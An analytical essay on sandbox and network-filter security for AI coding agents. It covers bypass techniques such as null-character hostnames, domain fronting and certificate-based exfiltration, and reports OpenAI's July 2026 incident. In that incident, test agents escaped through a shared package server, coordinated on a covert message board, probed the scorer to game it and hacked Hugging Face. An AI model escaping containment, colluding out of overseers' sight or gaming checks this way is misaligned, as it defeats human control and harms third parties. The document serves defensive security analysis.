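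The approval step did not prevent this because it applied only to commands that requested broader access than the session already had. The command that contacted the interface needed only a local connection, and the sandbox did not restrict connections, so it requested no extra access. Changing the setting then made later approvals unnecessary. OX tested this by starting two sessions with the same default settings and running the same command in both to write outside the project. The write succeeded in the session that had changed its setting, and the sandbox blocked it in the other.

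DeepSeek's sandbox was meant to limit only where commands could write. But that limit also depended on what commands could reach over the network, because one local service within reach could switch it off. Anthropic says in its documentation that file and network restrictions each need the other. It also warns that if a user lets sandboxed commands on a Mac connect to local services, any service that requires no login can act for those commands outside the sandbox.

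The interface tried to check whether requests were local, but it relied on an address supplied by the caller, much as sudo had relied on a hostname supplied by its user. A program on another machine could therefore pretend to be local, but only if the developer had made the interface reachable from outside, for example through a tunnel. Even a reliable check would not have stopped the agent, because the agent's commands really were local.

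DeepSeek fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-82533, on 27 August 2026. The security company VulnCheck published the record on 8 September with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

### Where the attacker is assumed to start

Whether a sandbox flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on what we assume the attacker can already do. For an agent sandbox, the natural assumption is that the attacker controls the commands run inside it. A sandbox escape can also happen without an attacker. In an engineering article on how it contains its agents, Anthropic lists careless users and misbehaving models among the risks, and reports that it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox.

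Google and Pillar disagreed about two of the seven July findings, both in Antigravity. One bypassed the Seatbelt restrictions and the other used a settings file for tasks that the editor runs. Google accepted both as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity and did not patch them. Techzine reports that Google considered the attacks hard to carry out because they depended on social engineering or on a developer trusting a malicious repository. Google also praised one of the reports as exceptionally good.

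Pillar replied that coding agents make trusting a poisoned repository an everyday risk. Google's argument is reasonable for an ordinary editor, where the developer decides whether to trust a project when opening it. That decision gives less protection when an agent goes on to read material the developer has never seen. Even in the developer's own project, a hostile instruction may arrive a month later in a bug report or an updated library. Pillar therefore has the better argument where such an instruction could trigger the flaw, while Google's lower rating fits an attack that works only if the developer opens a stranger's repository.

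The disagreement over Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, concerns an attacker who starts outside the sandbox. Cowork isolates the agent in a full virtual machine (Willison, 2026). On Windows, a service on the host passes commands into that machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found two weaknesses and told Anthropic about them on 20 March. One let commands run as root inside the virtual machine, and the other removed the limits on the machine's network access.

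Anthropic replied four days later that the findings did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. Such an attacker can normally read the user's files without Cowork. Armadin's chain also led from the host into the virtual machine and then out of a smaller sandbox within it. It did not give an agent inside the virtual machine a way to reach the host, so Anthropic's answer holds on the question of whether the agent could escape.

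Armadin was also concerned that a company's security software may have little view into a virtual machine on an employee's computer, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Cowork puts such a machine on the computers of people who aren't technical, and an intruder could use it to send out stolen data. This wouldn't give the intruder more privileges on the host, but the company might find the theft harder to notice. A vendor that considers only whether a flaw crosses the sandbox boundary would miss this risk.

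A similar flaw has a CVE entry even though it also requires an attacker to be running code as the user. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-7574* describes the flaw, which affects Cowork on Macs, with a severity score of 8.7. Cowork checked that the virtual machine's disk image existed and carried the expected version marker, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. An attacker could change the image once and have Cowork trust it at every later start. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) gives 23 June as the publication date and advises users to install a version later than 1.2278.0. The entry shows that other people in the field count such flaws as vulnerabilities when the attacker gains something lasting, though it doesn't show that Anthropic changed its view.

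Anthropic's objection could not apply to another Cowork case, from July 2026, because the attack began inside the virtual machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to become root there, then reached private keys and cloud credentials on the Mac through a shared directory. Cowork needs some shared directory to work on the user's documents, but this one was writable and gave root inside the virtual machine access to the host's entire file system. The researchers therefore did not have to break the virtual machine monitor. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people ran Cowork locally on Macs. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that Anthropic partially mitigated the issue.

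## Network filters that decide where an agent may connect

An agent that can read private keys, as in the last Cowork case, is of little use to an attacker unless it can also send them somewhere. Most sandboxes for coding agents can therefore limit network connections as well as file access, usually with an allow list of domains such as github.com.

### How an allow list works

In Claude Code, sandboxed commands cannot connect directly to the network. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that they must go through a proxy outside the sandbox. To download a file, a command sends the proxy the server's name. If that name is on the list of allowed servers, the proxy connects to the server and passes data in both directions.

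The list contains domain names because the alternatives are weaker. Computers connect to numerical IP addresses, which they find by looking up a name in DNS, the internet's directory. In a post about Vercel, a cloud company whose Sandbox product runs agents' code in microVMs, cramforce points out that blocking lookups would not stop a program that already has the address. Blocking by address is too coarse, because one address can host many domains. An ordinary web proxy handles only web traffic, and only from programs that use it.

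Vercel's filter works without that cooperation. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) reports that the host redirects every outgoing TCP connection (the type that most internet services use) and every DNS lookup through the filter. The filter runs outside the microVM, so the agent's code cannot modify it.

Both filters are privileged helpers, because they can connect to servers that the sandboxed code cannot reach. Like Tymshare's compiler, they use their own authority to act on a name the caller supplies. Most of the compiler's customers were honest, but a network filter exists because the code sending it requests may be hostile, and that code writes the hostname on which the filter bases its decision.

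A flaw in the filter can be as serious as a flaw in the virtual machine. In a 2026 bounty programme with rewards of up to $50,000, Vercel counted defeating the filter as breaking the sandbox's boundary, even if the attacker never left the microVM.

### One hostname, two readings

An allow list can include wildcards, which permit every name that ends in a given domain. A flaw in the proxy of Claude Code's sandbox let sandboxed code use a wildcard entry to reach servers not on the list. The flaw was present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available.

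SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes how the flaw worked, according to Aonan Guan, a security researcher who reported it. The proxy accepted hostnames containing a null character, which much system software treats as the end of a piece of text. The filter read the whole name and approved it because its ending was on the list, but the operating system stopped reading at the null character and connected to the server named before it.

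An attacker first needed to run code in the sandbox, for example through a prompt injection. That code could then send anything it could read to any server on the internet. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) lists cloud and GitHub credentials among the data at risk. Guan warned people who had a wildcard in their allow list and credentials on the same machine.

The proxy checked every connection, as complete mediation requires, but the operating system used a different name from the one the proxy had approved. The 2021 sudo flaw also came from two pieces of code with different assumptions about the same text. A filter can avoid this kind of error by rejecting characters that no valid hostname contains and using one interpretation of the name for both the check and the connection.

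Anthropic said its own security team had found the flaw first. The company published the fix in its open-source sandbox library on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Guan says 2.1.90, released in April, was the first safe version, but told Lyons that the timeline was not the main issue.

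Guan complained that Anthropic had issued no CVE number or security advisory and had not mentioned the flaw in its release notes. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "anyone can view" the change in the public code. That is true, but few users of a coding tool read the source history of a library inside it. Guan's argument is stronger, because an update protects only future sessions, and users whose credentials might already have leaked need to know about the flaw so they can replace them.

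He went further, saying that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox because its user wrongly believes that a boundary exists. This is too strong as a general rule, since the limits on writing files still worked and an attacker had to know about the flaw to exploit it. But it may be true for a user who relied on the sandbox to run an agent unattended on a machine full of credentials.

An earlier flaw in the same library, CVE-2025-66479, had a simpler cause. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* says that the library did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains, so an empty list meant to block all traffic could let all of it through. Claude Code received the fix on 26 November 2025, but the CVE entry names only the library. Guan asked for a separate entry for Claude Code, and Anthropic declined because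 the root cause was in the library. Vercel's filter blocks all traffic when the policy is empty, which is a safer way to interpret a missing list.

### What a filter can read in an encrypted connection

Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". A connection starts with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt what follows. The program that opens the connection normally sends the server's hostname unencrypted in its first message. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that the filter compares this name with the allow list and then forwards the connection without decrypting it.

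A filter that checks the hostname in the TLS handshake never reads the encrypted web request, which contains its own hostname. The two names normally match, but the agent's code writes both, so it can put an allowed name in the handshake and another site's name in the request, a technique called domain fronting. Hosting companies often serve many customers' sites from the same machines, and if the company accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that is not on the filter's list of allowed sites.

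This attack is limited because many hosting companies reject mismatched requests, and the connection still goes only to machines that serve the allowed name. Vercel recommends allowing narrow hostnames whose machines serve no other sites. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's proxy has the same weakness because it relies on a hostname from the client and does not decrypt the traffic.

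When sudo accepted a hostname from the caller, it could have checked it against the machine's real hostname. A network filter can't compare the hostname a client gives when connecting with the one inside the encrypted request unless it decrypts the request.

### How data leaves through an allowed domain

Even a filter that identified every server correctly could allow a harmful connection, because the harm depends on what the agent sends. A developer might allow github.com so that an agent can download a library. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so the same rule also lets the agent upload the developer's files to an attacker's repository. Docker's *Network policies*, which describes an experimental filter for Docker's agent sandboxes, warns that allowing such a broad domain permits access to everything users publish there.

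When Vercel introduced domain filtering, it said that compromised code could not send data out because the filter blocked every domain not on the allowed list. On 12 October 2026, the security start-up AIR published a flaw showing that blocking those domains does not guarantee that code cannot send data out.

The flaw involved checks on certificates, the digital documents that computers use in TLS to prove their identity. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that AIR's researchers made a certificate that sandboxed code could send to an approved server. The certificate caused that server to send a request to a server the attacker controlled, which carried data out of the sandbox. Vercel's filter detected only the connection to the approved server.

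The approved server was the confused deputy in this case. It could reach the attacker's server, which the agent could not, and its owner had never agreed to pass messages between them. The flaw is difficult to fix partly because the filter enforced its rule correctly. Vercel can change its own filter, but not how every approved server handles certificates.

AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, since the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

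DNS lookups can also carry data, because a program can put information into the names it looks up. Vercel applies its domain list to lookups too. But if a policy allows only ranges of IP addresses and no domains, the filter leaves lookups unrestricted, even when those addresses are all on a private network. An administrator could easily mistake such a policy for one of the strictest available.

Operators can reduce these risks by keeping the network open for less time. Vercel lets an operator change the network policy while a sandbox is running, so trusted setup code can install packages before the agent starts, and the operator can then close the connection. This works less well when an agent discovers mid-task that it needs another library. An approved package server can supply one, but that server has connections of its own.

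### What decryption adds and what it costs

A filter has to impersonate the server to decrypt a connection. It presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, reads the request and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The program accepts the certificate only if it trusts the filter's certificate authority, which issued it. Cloudflare (2026) uses this method in its sandboxes, creating a separate temporary authority for each sandbox and keeping the authority's private key outside it. Anyone with that key could impersonate websites to programs in that sandbox but not in others.

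A filter that decrypts traffic can prevent domain fronting by comparing the hostname in the TLS handshake with the one inside the request, or by overwriting the one inside the request. It can also restrict an agent to certain pages and operations on an allowed site. Decryption might also stop the attack AIR found, because the filter would conduct its own handshake with the approved server instead of forwarding the agent's, though neither AIR nor Vercel has publicly proposed this.

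The filter can also attach credentials to an agent's requests. Tuttle notes that Vercel's filter can replace credentials already in a request. If an agent tried to upload files with an attacker's GitHub token, the filter could substitute the team's token, which might not have permission to write to the attacker's repository. The protection depends on how limited the permissions of the team's token are.

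Network filter rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's filter, a rule for one part of a site selects which requests to change or redirect, and all other requests to that site go through unchanged. To block those other requests, an administrator must add a final rule that rejects them.

Decryption also breaks applications that accept only one particular certificate, because they refuse the filter's substitute. Docker's filter decrypts by default but lets users exempt these connections. It cannot add credentials to exempted connections or detect domain fronting in them.

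The more serious drawback of decryption is that it gives the filter more authority. A filter that only forwards encrypted traffic cannot reveal its contents, but one that decrypts it can read private data, has to interpret complete web requests from possibly hostile code, and may hold the developer's credentials. All of this becomes part of the trusted computing base. Vercel sensibly limits the problem by decrypting traffic only for domains whose rules require it, although domain fronting remains possible on the others.

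A recent flaw in Docker Sandboxes shows the risk of a filter that holds credentials. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the agent sends requests with a placeholder, which a proxy on the host replaces with the real key. A kit, a packaged agent configuration often written by a third party, specifies which domains should receive the key. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker had asked the developer to approve those domains and recorded the answer.

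But the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the kit's use of that service, not whether the key was going to one of the recorded domains. It sent the key wherever the current version of the kit specified. The author of an approved kit could therefore publish an update that redirected the key to their own server, and Docker would not ask the developer again. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs demonstrated this with a dummy key. The log showed the connection as allowed but did not show that the proxy had added a key.

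Docker recorded the right domains but failed to use them, whereas sudo-rs, which had a similar flaw in how it remembered logins, recorded the wrong account. Docker fixed its flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. Kennedy and Docker both rate it as medium severity under the newest scoring system, but Kennedy rates it high under the older one.

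Keeping keys in the proxy is still safer than putting them in the sandbox. To exploit Docker's flaw, an attacker needed a kit that the developer had approved. But Docker shares stored keys among all sandboxes on a machine by default, so one malicious kit could steal a key that every other agent on the machine was using.

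## The package server in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Docker's proxy shares keys among the sandboxes on one developer's machine. OpenAI shared a privileged helper on a much larger scale. It gave the agents in its research environment a common server for installing software packages. In July 2026, agents that should have had no internet access used this server to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

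### Why the server was there

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each training or evaluation run had its own container, in which an agent could use tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Some tasks allowed limited browsing through WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central controls, and others allowed no internet access.

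OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, so that containers could install packages without contacting public registries. It wanted to reduce the containers' direct contact with the outside world and make installation more reliable.

To do this job, Artifactory needed authority that the containers lacked. It could connect to the internet, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this access was for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages. It also stored files for many workloads, including some of the container images that OpenAI used to start the target machines in its evaluations, so anyone who controlled the server could influence what ran elsewhere. In July, agents put their own image in the server's store under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

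Many workloads also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. A shared credential is convenient, but it does not identify which agent sent a request, and an administrator cannot revoke it for one agent without cutting off the others. OpenAI had wanted its network controls to show which model was responsible for each action, and the shared credential made this harder.

The agents behind the July intrusion were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. To prove it has succeeded, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data from the target machine. OpenAI ran the test without the safety classifiers it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. These agents were skilled at breaking into computers, and they had access to the package server.

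### What OpenAI saw and decided

The first important misuse of the server began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. They used the credential that OpenAI had given them and did not break anything. On 26 May, agents also got Artifactory to connect to the internet for them.

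Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know about the board or the significance of the messages.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. This is the hardest of OpenAI's decisions to defend, since the responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their activity overloaded it late on 4 July.

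While investigating the outage on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July it had rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions, limited the kinds of requests agents could send and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

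With these measures in place, the rebuilt server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the new server came online, agents reached the internet through it again. Later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate flaw in Artifactory, also previously unknown.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined publicly exposed user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's next monitoring alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next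 day.

### How the server connected the agents

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

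OpenAI had intended these agents to work in isolation, and each had its own sandbox. But they all installed packages from the same Artifactory server, which does not isolate its users' activity from one another. The agents could see traces of what others had installed even before any of them began to communicate deliberately. On the July board, they left messages in directory names, which required only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

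This danger is the reason for Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. It is harder to fix than an ordinary vulnerability because a server can work as intended and still let agents communicate. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the old message board, but nothing in the new server prevented agents from starting another.

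The message board made each discovery more dangerous, because a weakness that might have let one agent escape for the length of its run became available to hundreds, including agents that OpenAI started days later. When one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, it posted them for the others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents reached some milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but gave the group useful information.

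In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that most of the effort seemed to go into learning how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped information on Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

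Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym includes some vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit in the required way. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents that misused the server in May also had tasks that depended on files they could not reach. In both months, agents turned to the package server when the sandbox lacked something that their task seemed to require. No hostile text from a stranger prompted them to do this, as it would in a prompt injection. The July agents were instructed to attack a target program as part of ExploitGym, but nobody had told them to attack Artifactory or Hugging Face.

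The figures for participation are fairly solid, although Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts. The finding about motive is an interpretation of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier events in training or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of those comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

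### The case that the exception was the weak point

The Stack, a technology news site, made this case soon after OpenAI's announcement. It pointed to a talk on 1 July by Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, who argued that microVMs were the best way to isolate agents. The Stack thought OpenAI had strengthened the sandbox but given too little attention to the package server, which it called "a vulnerable bridge across its security perimeter".

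The best evidence for this view came later, in OpenAI's account of 9 July. An agent that had gained root on the virtual machine containing its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which was an exception to the block.

Artifactory was a confused deputy because agents got it to use its internet access for things other than fetching packages. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but this held only if Artifactory refused every improper request. The server was a poor choice for that role because it is a large product with many features, and JFrog did not build it to contain hostile code. Over the summer, agents found flaws in several parts of it, including those that issue credentials, store container images and handle packages for particular programming languages.

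OpenAI also seems to have placed no effective limit on where the server could connect. The first outside site that agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which no package installation should require. A separate firewall could have applied the principle of least privilege by letting Artifactory contact only package registries. This could have blocked the connection to the bug tracker even after agents found the flaw.

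Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the server was "entirely unnecessary". He proposed that agents send package requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. This would have removed the live connection and the shared storage that agents could write to.

But people could not review requests from the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for these experiments, and an outside agent that handled the requests would itself be a privileged helper reading messages from possibly hostile code. Keirstead's idea is more practical for a fixed test like ExploitGym, because its operators could probably choose most of the packages before the run.

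### Other failures

The later report casts doubt on The Stack's conclusion, based on OpenAI's early statements, that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. On 9 July two agents separately gained root on the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so at least one layer inside the sandbox had failed before either agent reached the internet. OpenAI did not make microVMs compulsory for all workloads in this environment until 20 July, so the design Bhardwaj recommended may not have covered all of them before then. By the time of his talk, agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory for five weeks.

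On 19 July, agents also exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root on one of OpenAI's machines. From there, they moved through connected systems and became administrators of a research cluster. The flaw was already public, so the failure was in not updating the machine in time. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the kernel flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, together with a JFrog flaw that the agents had also used.

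This is weaker evidence against The Stack's argument than it first appears. OpenAI says the activity on its own infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In addition, the machine ran Artifactory, and the agents took it over by breaking out of the server's own container, so they reached the outdated kernel through the exception. The episode therefore shows how much more the agents could do once they controlled the server, because OpenAI had not isolated it well from the systems around it.

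On 26 May, agents also got out through a second service, WebCache, and used it to create a repository and run a small proxy of their own on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion. The May escape is evidence against blaming only flaws in one JFrog product, but it supports the broader claim that the isolation was weakest at its exceptions, since WebCache was also an exception.

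The most serious objection is that people had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, OpenAI had evidence of both the messages and the internet access but did not act on it effectively. On 27 June, it let the run continue. After the July outage, it repaired the flaw it had found and restarted the evaluations within two days, without recognising that the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

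OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. Other tools did raise alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so Keirstead was too harsh in suspecting, in July, that the environment had no monitoring apart from recordings of the models' output. The larger problem was how staff responded to the first two alerts.

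Better-behaved models might never have probed the package server. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. But ExploitGym is meant to measure what models can do without such restraints, so the sandbox had to be secure without them.

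These failures explain why the agents stayed free for so long and did so much damage. The main way out, however, was a service OpenAI had deliberately made available. A quicker response would have limited the harm, but the first agents to find a flaw in Artifactory would still have reached the internet.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan covers network security, monitoring, training and incident response. The changes most relevant to sandboxes correspond to particular failures:

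| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet and one another through Artifactory | OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain |
| Many workloads shared one credential | OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July |
| The ban on internet access depended on one service | High-risk workloads have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster |
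| Agents got out through WebCache | High-risk workloads can use only a cached service, for specific purposes, and others need case-by-case permission |
| Agents escaped from containers | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Unknown flaws and an outdated kernel remained in place | OpenAI is building automated tests that use its own models to look for weaknesses |
| Staff did not act on early signs | Monitors now read models' reasoning during evaluations, and serious alerts come with a deadline for pausing the work |

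Removing Artifactory is the most direct remedy, but agents will still need packages. Whatever supplies them will be part of the trusted computing base for the rule against internet access. If many agents can write to it, or even see one another's requests, they could turn it into another message board without exploiting any flaw. A replacement therefore has to keep each agent's activity separate as well as refuse improper connections.

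A second layer of network control helps only if it does not allow the same exception as the first. The control that refused the agent's direct connection on 9 July worked correctly, but the agent got around it by using a service it was allowed to contact. A second control that also trusted this service would have made no difference. OpenAI seems to have understood this, because its plan also restricts indirect paths through shared services and stops a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These restrictions address the July failure more directly than adding layers does.

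Automated testing suits the problem because OpenAI's models have already found flaws in this kind of software. OpenAI rightly points out that one successful test is not enough, since several unrelated changes can open a gap over days or weeks. A change of this kind made Tymshare's compiler unsafe.

On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it had to stop. Under the new rule, responders to the most serious alerts should instead pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule still depends on a monitor to raise the alert, and these monitors are AI models too. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

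The incident has slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was accepting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and it paused some training while it strengthened its systems. In late August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. The package server had helped OpenAI avoid such delays by letting agents install what they needed without waiting for permission.

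### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

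The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. The company also said it had worked extensively and openly to understand and correct the problem.

No court has ruled on this yet, but OpenAI's own report supports part of the state's argument. In early May, OpenAI might reasonably have thought an escape through a package server was unlikely. By 7 July, when it restarted the evaluations, it knew that agents had taken over that server once, and some of its staff had known since May that agents could use it to reach the internet. OpenAI had good reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw, even though it could not have predicted which one they would find.

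## How much review each exception needs

Linux distributions regularly have to decide whether to let a program that someone else wrote act with more authority than its callers, as OpenAI had to with its package server. SUSE, which publishes Linux distributions, has a written rule that its security team must review certain kinds of privileged helper before they enter the distribution. The team publishes much of what it finds, as well as reviews that found nothing.

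### What triggers a review

Under openSUSE's *Package security guidelines*, a package may not include a setuid program until the security team has read its source code and approved it. (openSUSE is the community distribution from which SUSE derives commercial products.) Packagers also need a review to add a service on D-Bus, the message system through which Linux programs send requests to daemons, or a new polkit rule about who may make those requests. The guidelines also require review for login modules, scheduled jobs, device files, directories that every user can write to, extra sudoers files, and some settings for the cleanup service that deleted snap-confine's directory.

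An automated check enforces the rule. If a package contains a listed item that the team hasn't approved, it fails to build in the project that feeds the distribution. The same problem doesn't stop the build in a packager's own project, so development can continue there. To get approval, the packager files a request. A team member reads the code, records any problems, and approves the package, asks for changes or declines it. openSUSE tells packagers to expect the review to take a week or two, sometimes longer.

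For a setuid program, the packager must also explain why it needs the setuid bit. openSUSE usually prefers to leave the bit off and tell administrators how to turn it on. This saves a lot of reviewing because the program then has no extra authority to misuse.

Some approvals cover a file's exact contents as well as its name. For these files, the check stores a fingerprint of the contents. If a new version of the package changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the package won't build until the team reviews the file again. Changes to comments and spacing don't require another review. Follow-up reviews are usually quicker than the first.

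A follow-up of this kind caught a mistake in iio-sensor-proxy, a service that gives programs access to a laptop's sensors. After its D-Bus configuration changed, the SUSE Security Team found that a new compass request needed no permission, although similar requests did. The likely harm was small, and the developers fixed the mistake.

But a fingerprint of a configuration file doesn't detect changes to the program itself, so a developer could rewrite most of a root daemon, leave its D-Bus configuration alone and pass this check. Rtkit, a daemon that gives ordinary programs priority use of the processor, is present by default on openSUSE, Debian and Fedora. According to the SUSE Security Team (2026), more than a decade had passed since its last review when a change in its D-Bus configuration prompted a new one. The rule had given nobody a reason to look sooner. Fortunately for users, the reviewers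 thought the design was good enough to prevent major problems, though they disliked parts of it.

### What reviewers look for

In November 2023, openSUSE's packagers asked for reviews of many components from KDE 6, a new version of a popular Linux desktop. SUSE Security Team's *KDE6 release* (2024) explains what the reviewers check in such a batch.

A typical D-Bus service runs as root and accepts several kinds of request. Polkit protects a request only if the service calls it to check authorization, so the reviewers check that the service does this for every sensitive request. They also check that the service rejects the request if polkit denies authorization, since some programs call polkit and then ignore the result. If the service opens files that its caller controls, the reviewers look for ways to redirect it to other files.

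They also consider who can send requests. By default, every account on the machine, including the restricted accounts that network daemons run under, can contact most D-Bus services. An attacker who takes over one of those daemons gains little directly, but can look for a carelessly written root service.

The most far-reaching KDE flaw was in a few lines of configuration. KDE builds its root helpers with the KAuth framework, which generates a file for each helper that controls who may contact it over D-Bus. In the release candidate, these files let everyone contact every service on the D-Bus system bus, including non-KDE services that normally accept only certain callers. Installing one KDE package could therefore expose another project's daemon, even if both programs were correct. The reviewers noticed this late in their work, but KDE fixed it before the release.

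KDE's font installer was a plainer violation of least privilege. Its root helper only needed to install or remove a named font, but it could copy, move or delete almost any file, and one polkit rule covered all these actions. By default the caller needed an administrator's password, and the reviewers wrote that developers often consider this enough protection. But administrators can change polkit's rules, and one who removed the password requirement so that staff could install fonts would also let them become root.

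A helper for configuring the login screen accepted file names from its caller and opened those files as root. The reviewers recommended that callers send an open file descriptor instead, which would limit the helper to files the caller could open. This is essentially the fix that Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. But KAuth could not pass file descriptors, and KDE did not redesign either helper in time for the release.

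DrKonqi, KDE's tool for examining crashes, did accept a descriptor for its output directory. But Linux allows directories to be opened only for reading, and checks a process's permission to add a file only when the process tries to add one. A user could therefore pass DrKonqi's root service a directory the user could only read, and the service would create files there. AppArmor's control files had the same defect. When the reviewers published, they were still discussing a fix with the developers.

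### Flaws caught and flaws missed

The team's clearest success came in August 2025, when it found a security flaw in a release candidate of systemd 258 (SUSE Security Team, 2025). The flaw was in systemd-machined, a daemon that manages containers and virtual machines. A new request let logged-in users register their existing containers without a password. The user identified the container by one of its processes, but the daemon did not check that the process belonged to that user or was inside a container. A user could therefore make the daemon treat the host as a container and get a root session on it.

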